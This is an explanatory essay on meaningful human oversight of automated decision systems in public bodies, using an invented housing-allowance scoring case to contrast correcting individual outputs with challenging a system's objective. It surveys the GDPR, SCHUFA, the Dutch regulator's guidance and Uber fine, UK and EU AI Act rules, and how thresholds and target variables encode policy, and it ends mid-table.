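# Meaningful human oversight of AI in public decisions, and the power to challenge a system's objectives

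## Decision systems, overseers and the three abilities that give oversight substance

Human oversight of AI in public decisions means giving people the responsibility and some of the power to supervise software that helps a public body make decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a place on a training course, or whose visa application an official examines more closely. Most rules for such software call for human oversight. Much of the discussion concerns individual decisions, where a person may catch an error before it does harm. Whether the software has the right objective is a separate question, and a person who can correct individual decisions may not have the power to raise it.

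In an invented case, an agency pays a housing allowance to people on low incomes, and the minister in charge has promised that everyone will receive the right amount. The agency buys software that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the chance that a check would find an overpayment. If a claim scores above 70, the agency stops the payment until an official has looked at the file. An official opens the file of a cleaner who has three employers, hours that change every week and a score of 83. The official rings the cleaner, checks the payslips, finds the declared income correct, overrides the score and releases the payment.

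That is real power, and the official used it well. But suppose the official notices that nearly every file in the queue belongs to someone with irregular hours, and wonders why the agency predicts overpayments when the promise was to pay the right amount. People with irregular hours sometimes receive too little as well. Nobody looks for these underpayments because the software learned from old checks in which staff had recorded only the money the agency could claim back. The screen has a button for reversing a score and a box for the reason, but no place to ask why the agency predicts overpayments. The official's manager, who did not choose the software either, would not know where to send that question.

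A *decision system* is the software and the procedure around it (here, the queue, the stopped payment and the review), which together make, recommend or rank decisions about people. The *caseworker* is the official who sees the score and decides the case. An *override*, such as the reversal in this case, is a human decision to depart from the system's output in one case. The *policy owner* decides what the system is for. Here that is the minister, but elsewhere it may be an agency head or a legislature. The *policy goal* is what the public body says it wants, in this case "Everyone receives the right amount". The *objective* is the aim actually built into the system, here finding overpayments, and it follows from technical choices such as the outcome the model learns to predict and the score at which payment stops. An *overseer* is any person or body responsible for monitoring the system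 and intervening in it. The caseworker may be one, and so may an audit team that never opens an individual file. *Affected people* are the cleaner, the other claimants and the groups they belong to, including underpaid claimants whose files never reach the queue.

### A wrong output and a wrong objective

A caseworker who reverses the 83 is arguing that the output is wrong for this person, while one who asks why the agency looks only for overpayments is arguing that the system has the wrong objective. Payslips can settle the argument about the cleaner, but deciding what the agency ought to look for takes figures on the whole caseload, including the claims that the software did not flag, and a view of what the allowance is for. A caseworker or a tribunal can correct one payment, but only the policy owner, or someone acting with the policy owner's authority, can change what the system predicts.

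Neither kind of error implies the other. The objective could be wrong even if the scores were perfectly accurate and 83 in every hundred claims with the cleaner's score did contain an overpayment. A system with a sensible objective will still misjudge some people because their records are out of date. A run of similar overrides is often a clue that the objective is wrong, but somebody has to collect them and consider that possibility.

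Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. According to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), an organisation facing a successful objection had to review critically the criteria behind the decision, but had no duty to change them or add others. Bygrave, a legal scholar, thought the review might well lead it to do so anyway.

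The British school exams of 2020 show the same gap on a larger scale. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades according to each school's past performance, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the handling of personal data by EU institutions, treats the episode as a failure of authority. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Both were well placed to question the system's objective by asking whether a school's history should affect a pupil's grade at all.

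The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" when that involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. It focuses on real-time oversight because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. This reasoning is sound for outputs. But the "quality" of a decision depends on a standard, and by the standard built into the housing system, a caseworker who finds more overpayments is doing better work.

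Oversight of a system's objective requires three abilities. Someone has to be able to recognise the objective, which may differ from the policy goal and may not appear in any document. Someone has to be able to contest it before a person or body with the power to change it. And the affected people need some influence over it, since they know things about their own circumstances that neither the caseworker nor the minister does. This division is analytical, not a legal test, so an agency does not break the law merely by lacking one of these abilities. People can also have one ability without the others. For example, an auditor may see what a system optimises but have nobody to tell, and a claimants' association may have a seat on an advisory board without ever learning what the model predicts.

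### Where the demand for oversight came from

The European demand is older than the technology it now governs. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces it to France in the 1970s, where a news report revealed SAFARI, a government plan to bring together everything the state held on each citizen under a single identifier. The scandal led to the data protection law of 1978. The government's draft prohibited fully automated decisions in courts and public administration. Parliament extended the prohibition to private actors and barred courts from using even software that only supported a decision. The legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States. They conceded that human decisions were fallible too, but they feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Djeffal observes that they were legislating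 more for a distant scenario than for any system then in use.

Few countries followed until the 1995 directive obliged every EU member state to adopt a rule on automated decisions. While drafting the directive, the European Commission gave two reasons for the rule. First, powerful institutions that based decisions on a person's "data shadow" would leave that person unable to influence them. Second, a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it, a tendency that psychologists now study as automation bias. Bygrave regards the loss of influence as the central concern, but the directive addressed it only with a right that one person could use against one decision. A revised version of the rule survives in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

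The word "meaningful" owes much of its popularity to the debate over autonomous weapons. In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, a critique of UK policy on these weapons, which argued that international law should contain a positive obligation to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase from there to the United Nations talks on such weapons, where it was a central theme by 2014, and then to AI ethics more broadly. They find no universally accepted definition and report that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous.

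Part of the trouble is that the phrase "meaningful human control" lost its object. Researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, pointed out that Article 36 had called for control over individual attacks, and that others soon repeated the phrase without mentioning attacks. Some then took it to mean control over weapon systems, and others control over a weapon's critical functions. A demand for "meaningful human oversight" of a benefits system is similarly unclear unless it specifies whether the human should oversee the payment to the cleaner or the agency's decision to search for overpayments.

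The weapons debate remains unsettled. In its 18 November statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross was still urging states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days later, a review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

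A set of non-binding guidelines became the reference point for civilian AI in Europe. An independent group set up by the European Commission published them on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Human agency and oversight is the first of their seven requirements. The Commission endorsed all seven the same day, which brought three labels into wide use.

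### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The labels appear in a footnote to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A *human in the loop* intervenes in every decision cycle of the system, which the Commission said "is neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A *human on the loop* can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A *human in command* oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

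Only the human in command clearly has control over the system's objective. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) explicitly gives this person ultimate authority over what the system is for, as in public policy or defence. In the paper's worked example, however, a researcher in a clinical trial approves, modifies or rejects the system's predictions of safety risks. The researcher is checking outputs, not controlling the objective. An agency could easily make the same mistake by describing a caseworker with an override button as "in command".

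The other two labels have caused more confusion, because writers use "in the loop" for almost any human involved with a machine. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal test of what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision can result, the human is in the loop and works as a gate. If a decision results anyway, and the human can only prevent, change or override it, the human is on the loop and works as a switch. On an established scale of automation, a computer that acts once a human approves sits one step below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a change of kind, from gate to switch.

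Whether the caseworker is a gate or a switch depends on the decision. In the housing agency, the cleaner's payment restarts only if the caseworker releases it, so the caseworker is a gate for that decision. No human took part in the decision to stop the payment. For that decision the caseworker is at most a switch, which somebody reaches only after the rent money has failed to arrive.

An overseer on the loop may act in real time, before an output takes effect, or may review logs or weekly figures and correct how the system behaves from then on, which leaves earlier decisions unchanged. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory mode, in which a human sets limits before the system runs, inspects what it does and then revises the limits. Here the human judges whether "the space of permissible decisions" has the right bounds, rather than whether a given decision was acceptable. Of all the forms of runtime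 involvement in the taxonomy, this comes closest to control over an objective. However, a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design, not oversight. By that measure, the housing agency's decision to predict overpayments is open to oversight only if someone can reopen it.

A person can have a role in this scheme without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. A caseworker who must click "approve" on every file and does so without reading is only a gate. They conclude that the EU AI Act may protect people better than the GDPR rule. Article 14 of the Act calls for effective oversight of high-risk systems, while a human presence in the chain could satisfy the GDPR rule as worded. Often, though, the only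 plausible overseer is the person already working the gate, who may lose critical distance by helping to run the process. For this situation, Baum and Laux suggest layered oversight, in which the caseworker handles files and someone independent reviews aggregate patterns. In the housing agency, that reviewer would be more likely to notice that the queue consists of people with irregular hours.

They also distinguish a human who could have reached the same judgment without the machine from one whose judgment depends on how the machine presents the world. Their example is an intensive care clinician who, after long exposure to an early-warning system, has come to see which patients are in danger as the system does, and continues to do so even when overriding an alert. A caseworker who has learned from years of scores what a suspicious claim looks like is in a similar position, and may be the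 person least likely to find the objective odd.

The taxonomy is a conceptual proposal, and Baum and Laux chose not to survey existing usage. Their terms differ from the older ones. The European Commission counted intervention during the design cycle as being on the loop, whereas Baum and Laux leave out ordinary design choices. Both vocabularies are in use, so a public body learns very little from a supplier's promise of "a human in the loop" until the supplier explains what happens when that human does nothing.

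### Why public bodies are a special case

Someone turned down by one bank can try another, but the cleaner cannot take the claim to another housing agency with a better model. Many people who depend on such an agency also have little money or time for a dispute. Because they cannot put pressure on the agency by leaving, as a firm's dissatisfied customers can, some form of challenge has to take the place of that pressure.

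A public body can also act only under powers that the law gives it. It has to treat like cases alike and justify its decisions, and courts can review them. Choosing an objective is a use of those powers, even when it looks like a technical step. For example, a statute on housing allowances leaves room for interpretation. Caseworkers used to interpret it case by case, sometimes inconsistently, whereas software applies one reading to everybody. The discretion then moves to whoever specified the model, quite possibly an engineer at a private supplier who has never handled a claim and is not accountable to voters. Caseworkers usually have to explain in writing why they depart from the software's result, but not why they agree with it.

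Bygrave expected the 1995 rule to matter less for public bodies than for firms, since administrative law in many countries already gave people broad rights of appeal against government decisions. Such rights do help people challenge outputs. The cleaner can appeal against the stopped payment and may well win, but winning would not by itself oblige the agency to start looking for people it has underpaid.

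None of this gives a caseworker or a claimant the right to choose the objective. The minister has a democratic mandate that they lack, and may have good reasons to search for overpayments first, such as a limited budget or a critical audit. A power to contest the objective would require the minister to explain those reasons to someone entitled to question them.

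## What the law asks of a human overseer

No major law on automated decisions explicitly gives a caseworker or a claimant the right to challenge a system's objectives. Instead, these laws require someone to look at the case who has enough knowledge and authority to depart from the system's output. Most of these requirements apply to a decision about one individual. A few extend to the system's objective, but usually by placing a duty on the public body rather than giving the overseer a power.

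### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

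Human review therefore has two functions. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is also something the organisation may have to provide. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, separates the two in its account of the British version of the rule. Because of the first function, an organisation might try to escape the rule by adding a reviewer in name only. In joint guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

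The rule treats the housing agency's two decisions about the cleaner differently. The software stops the payment on its own, and losing the rent money is surely significant for someone on a low income, so the agency needs a law that authorises the stop. The caseworker's decision to release the payment, after checking the facts, is much more than a token gesture. But the caseworker would pass the test just as easily if the agency had built its software to look for something absurd, because the test concerns the power to change the result for the cleaner, not the agency's reasons for predicting overpayments.

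The EU Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA's view was that it had only prepared a figure and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, applicants would lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the company that could would have no duty to do so.

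After SCHUFA, having a human at the end of the process does not necessarily take a system outside Article 22. If the housing agency's caseworkers confirm nearly every flag, the score may count as the decision. How far this applies to public bodies is disputed in the Netherlands. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), advised the government on software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for checking. It concluded in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that such selection needs no specific legislation if any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. A member of parliament then asked whether the European interpretation was stricter than the AP's, and the state secretary for justice addressed the question in *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). The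 housing agency would not meet even the AP's condition, because it stops payments before anyone opens the file.

In SCHUFA, the Court drew on the GDPR's preamble to list safeguards that bear on how a score is built, including suitable statistical procedures, the correction of inaccuracies and the prevention of discriminatory effects. A caseworker's override does not satisfy these safeguards. But whether the rule applies depends on how heavily others rely on the score. An accurate, well-documented and non-discriminatory prediction of overpayments could meet all these safeguards while the agency continued to ignore underpayments.

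### The Dutch guidance and the Uber fine

The word "meaningful" was still vague, and on 23 July 2025 the AP published guidance on it. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, and should understand AI well enough to do so. The interface should present data in context and avoid encouraging automation bias. Reviewers need manageable workloads, suitable timing and genuine authority to override. The organisation should document its policies, train its staff and monitor measures such as the override rate.

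The AP's consultation draft from March, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether further information matters. An algorithm might treat a very large sum as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from an address field left empty because the person's address is confidential for their protection. A human would quickly see why either output was wrong.

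Two passages in the draft come closer to addressing the system's objective. In the first, the AP observes that when developers turn a policy into code, they or their client choose which factors and exceptions count. A reviewer can restore some of the lost nuance by departing from the algorithm, but only for one person at a time. The second describes an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and instructs both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The AP offers this as an example of how an organisation's interests can hinder meaningful intervention. If so, an objective imposed from above can make a review meaningless even when the reviewer has plenty of time, good training and a working override button. A housing agency that judged its caseworkers by the money they recovered would run the same risk.

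However, the AP did not make the choice of objective part of its test. The draft leaves aside whether an algorithm is appropriate for a given process. It cautions designers against "tunnel vision", because attention to the details of human review may hide the fact that the decision itself is "inherently unethical". According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, some respondents to the consultation argued that meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on data and processes that people cannot understand.

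In its July press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the AP also left open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when a decision affects someone substantially. Both questions would matter to an agency that describes a stopped payment as a provisional administrative step.

The guidance is advisory, but the AP also enforces the rule. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. A human rights organisation had taken complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL. The case went to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud, and suspended or permanently deactivated them when customer ratings were too low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding against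 Uber to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which cut off the drivers' income from the platform. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber disputes part of this account. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives examples of what the software treated as possible fraud, such as needless detours that raise the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. Uber told Reuters that these suspensions were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The company has appealed. There was no final court decision when the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's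 data protection authorities, summarised the case on 8 October in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that the GDPR does not prohibit scoring drivers or deactivating them. Uber could therefore have kept the same rating threshold and avoided this breach of Article 22 by having people with real authority review each case before deactivation. The AP did not have to decide whether a few bad ratings justify ending someone's livelihood, which is a question about the system's objective, to impose one of the largest fines in GDPR history.

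In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that under the proposed text an organisation could decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a system of safeguards. Most organisations may now let software make significant decisions alone if they provide the safeguards. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data,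 such as health or ethnicity.

Article 22A puts the regulators' standard into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22C gives the person information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Under Article 22D, a minister can decide by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* contain matching provisions for the police and other law-enforcement bodies, and the Act requires Parliament to approve any such regulations. A government that uses decision systems can therefore propose how much human involvement its own departments need.

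*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that the four safeguards do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the outcome. If the housing agency continued every payment until a caseworker had properly reviewed the file, the cleaner would be better off in practice but would lose the right under Article 22C to contest the result.

Many systems probably fall outside the rule in this way. Only 1 per cent of UK businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024, and the ICO thinks this is partly because organisations classify their software as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". Only 2 per cent of organisations using AI reported no human oversight. The government's register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including tools for detecting benefit fraud and scoring claims for Universal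 Credit, the main working-age benefit.

The ICO published its guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a consultation draft on 31 March 2026. It covers what makes a decision "solely" automated and what each safeguard requires, and it will contribute to a statutory code of practice on AI. The guidance still focuses on decisions, including how organisations should enable people to contest them.

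Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law to go further, and in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) highlights the committee's remark that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. The committee also recommended prior approval for high-risk systems, which could allow a challenge to a system's objective because somebody outside the public body would examine the system before anyone used it. The government's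 response was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared three days later.

Huq looks to a much older common-law duty for decisions that an official signs. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out a plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock said the issue was whether the minister had "ask[ed] himself the right question" and taken reasonable steps to gather the information needed to answer it. The *Tameside* duty applies whether or not the decision-maker uses a computer. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from, whether they were relevant or how good they were.

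This is the British test most likely to support a challenge to a system's objective, because it starts with whether the official asked the right question. Suppose the housing statute tells officials to decide whether a tenant is receiving the correct amount. An official who stops a payment based only on the score has instead answered whether a check would probably find an overpayment. A tenant's lawyer could raise that mismatch in court. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers a broader use of the duty, against public bodies that fail to collect data on their own administrative processes. The housing agency would be a good test case because it has never recorded underpayments.

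The courts apply the duty lightly, though. A public body decides how much to inquire, and a judge intervenes only if no reasonable body could have thought the inquiry sufficient. If the tenant wins, the agency must usually decide again, but it may use the same software and add a fuller note to the file. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gave a lecture on where judicial review is suited to scrutinising automated decisions and where it is not yet.

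### The EU AI Act

Unlike Article 22, which regulates decisions, the AI Act regulates systems. Its high-risk category includes software that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, as well as certain systems in employment, migration and law enforcement. The human oversight rules for this category do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support measures in place first. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

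Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the body that develops or supplies the system. The provider has to deliver it in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14(4) lists them under letters:

- (a) They can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. A caseworker should know, for example, that the scores are less reliable for people whose earnings vary. A queue full of people with irregular hours might count as an anomaly, unless the provider expected it and said so in the instructions.
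- (b) They can "remain aware" of automation bias. The caseworker should know that an 83 on the screen makes a file look suspicious before anyone has read it.
- (c) They can "correctly interpret" the output, with whatever tools are available. An 83 does not mean, for instance, that the cleaner is probably a fraudster. This ability goes some way towards recognising the objective, since nobody can interpret a score without knowing what it predicts.
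- (d) They can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This is the caseworker's power to release the payment.
- (e) They can intervene in the operation of the system or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Unlike an override, a stop can affect every claim in the queue.

Article 26 places duties on the deployer, the body that uses the system, because an agency could forbid its staff to use the five possibilities even when the system offers them all. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the 2026 amendments kept this duty, although they softened the general duty to promote AI literacy among staff. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's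 instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

The Act does not say how senior the overseer should be or what authority they have beyond the five abilities. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find that lawyers and policymakers expect human oversight to correct bias, make someone accountable and bring empathy into decisions. They judge that the Act only partially supports these expectations, for reasons that include its division of oversight duties between provider and deployer and its lack of provisions on oversight by organisations. This last omission matters most for detecting a wrong objective, because the signs usually lie in patterns across many files.

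### Public agencies in the United States and Canada

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Because the definition depends on how much the output counts in the decision, a human signature does not by itself exempt a system from the rules, although it can in the UK. Agencies must test high-impact systems, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, affected people should have timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

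Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that supports an official's decision as well as software that makes the decision itself. A federal department rates the system's likely impact from Level I to Level IV. At Levels I and II the software may decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision must have a way to challenge it.

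Both countries ask agencies to assess a system's purpose before they use it, which could lead them to question its objective early. The human reviewer gets involved later, once there is a case to review. A Canadian official who makes the final decision at Level IV has full authority over an applicant's result, but the directive gives the official no authority over what the software predicts.

### How far these duties reach the objective

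Much of the law's wording suggests that a person may refuse an output or stop a system, but not question what the system is for. Both the GDPR and the UK rules let people contest "decisions", and the AI Act ties the power to override to a "particular situation". The Act also defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider intends, and gives an overseer no stated power to revise it. Stopping the system does not settle what it should pursue when somebody switches it on again.

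Article 14(2) of the AI Act supports a good argument on the other side. It requires oversight to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights that may emerge when a system "is used in accordance with its intended purpose". A system can therefore do exactly what its provider intended and still present a risk that overseers are there to catch. For example, most of the people with irregular hours in the housing agency's queue might be women or migrants. If the caseworker reports the pattern and the agency concludes that there is a risk of discrimination, Article 26 obliges the agency to suspend the system and notify the provider. If the risk comes from the choice to train the model on old checks for overpayments, retraining it on the same checks will not remove the risk, and someone will have to reconsider what the model predicts.

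Regulators and courts have made comparable demands under other laws. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, the AP told the Dutch tax authority that, without specific legislation, it may use automated risk selection only if it has examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and periodically checks that none occurs. Having an official review each selected file is not enough to meet that condition, because discrimination in selection shows up only across many files. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the English Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its duty to consider equality by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court considered this an important safeguard but held that it did not satisfy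 the duty.

This argument succeeds where the objective threatens a legally protected right, but it is much weaker where the objective is lawful and merely poor. If the people with irregular hours were a fair cross-section of the population, searching only for overpayments might not be discrimination in law, and the agency could defend it as a choice about how to spend a limited budget. A *Tameside* challenge might still succeed if officials treated the score as an answer to the question in the statute, but they could avoid that by using the score only to choose which files to open first.

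Even where the law covers a system's objective, it seldom puts the overseer in charge of challenging it. The deployer decides whether there is enough reason to suspend the system, and a claimant or campaign group has to bring the case to court. The caseworker can report the pattern and, with the right authority, stop the system. Stopping it gives the caseworker considerable leverage, because the agency then has to discuss what happens next. But none of these laws expressly obliges the agency to include the caseworker in that discussion, or to explain why the restarted system will still look only for overpayments.

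## How a policy goal becomes the objective a system pursues

The housing minister promised that everyone would receive the right amount, but the software ended up checking only for overpayments. This happened through a series of smaller decisions, without anyone having to break the promise openly. Most of those decisions probably looked technical to the people who made them.

### From a promise to a stopped payment

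A policy goal is usually too broad to settle what a system should do. "The right amount" does not tell anyone how many recovered overpayments would justify leaving one honest tenant without rent money. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, set out what a policy owner would have to specify in advance. From the algorithms on offer, the policy owner would choose the algorithm A with the highest value of

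F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + w₂ρ₂(A) + …

Here g measures success at the main aim, such as lower unemployment. Each ρ is a statistic about society that the policy owner also cares about, such as the change in unemployment among women, and its weight w sets how much it counts. Ministers seldom supply these weights, so whoever builds the system has to, and leaving a statistic out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

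Ideally, elected officials would decide whether to use a system, and under what rules, before anyone designed it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* (Haeri, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) describes this sequence but also reports that the decision often starts at a much lower level. For example, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed a predictive policing model in-house.

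The next choice is the population, meaning whose records the model learns from and whom it will score. Data managers often base this choice on what data are available. The housing agency had records of claims that staff had checked, so the model learned nothing from tenants whose claims were never checked or from people who gave up halfway through the form. Leaving them out is a judgment about whose problems the system should address, even if the only reason was that their data did not exist.

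Analysts and a programme manager then choose the target variable. This turns the goal into a question that a model can answer from data, a step data scientists call *problem formulation*. The housing agency chose overpayments, but it could have chosen the difference between each payment and the tenant's entitlement, which would also count underpayments. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) argue that public-sector outcomes are unusually hard to formulate because agencies define them "poorly and inconsistently". They spent eight months in a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. Most algorithms in that field predict risk, and an agency can reduce risk without improving children's lives. Saxena and colleagues prefer outcomes that draw on a family's strengths, though these are harder to find in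 administrative records.

If the records do not contain the outcome, somebody has to choose a proxy for it. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a proxy measures what it stands for. For example, an overpayment found by a check is a proxy for an actual overpayment, but a poor one if staff mostly checked people with irregular hours. Australia's Robodebt scheme used annual income averaged over fortnights as a proxy for what people had earned in each fortnight. The person who extracts the data often chooses the proxy, and may not know which people the records misrepresent.

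Training adjusts the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual loss on one past claim is −log p if the check found an overpayment and −log(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the predicted probability of an overpayment. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss if the check found an overpayment and 2.3 if it did not. The software adds up the losses for all past claims, which count equally by default, so a group with few claims has little influence on the model. A data scientist can give some claims more weight, and normally decides whether to do so without consulting anyone outside the team.

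The same data scientist, perhaps with a lawyer's advice, may add a fairness term, which penalises the model for treating groups differently, or may adjust the scores afterwards. But fairness has competing definitions. One requires that the same share of men and women receive support. Another requires equal error rates, so that women who need support are as likely to get it as men who need it. If men and women differ in how often they need support, no useful model can satisfy both definitions exactly. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) points out that equal shares would ignore real differences in people's chances of finding work.

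The remaining choices are the threshold and the action taken when it is crossed. Operations managers usually choose the action. The housing agency stops the payment, but it could have telephoned the tenant and kept paying. The tenant would then have lost ten minutes to a false alarm instead of the rent payment, so the agency could reasonably have set a much lower threshold.

### What a threshold implies

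Let a be the cost of a false alarm, here a payment stopped for no good reason, and m the cost of a miss, here an overpayment that goes unnoticed. A claim has probability p of containing an overpayment. If the agency stops the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)a. If it lets the payment go, the expected cost is pm. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

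(1 − p)a < pm, which rearranges to p > a / (a + m).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should act when the probability is above 0.2. If the two are equally bad, it should act above 0.5. The formula also works backwards, so a threshold of 70 on the housing agency's scale implies that a wrongly stopped payment is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed overpayment. That view may be defensible, but quite possibly nobody at the agency ever expressed it.

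Suppose the model estimates the probability of an overpayment in each of 1,000 claims. It gives 700 claims a probability of 10 per cent, 200 claims 30 per cent, 80 claims 60 per cent and 20 claims 80 per cent. Suppose also that these probabilities are exactly right, so that 194 of the claims contain an overpayment.

| Threshold | Payments stopped | Overpayments caught | Payments stopped wrongly | Overpayments missed |
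|---|---|---|---|---|
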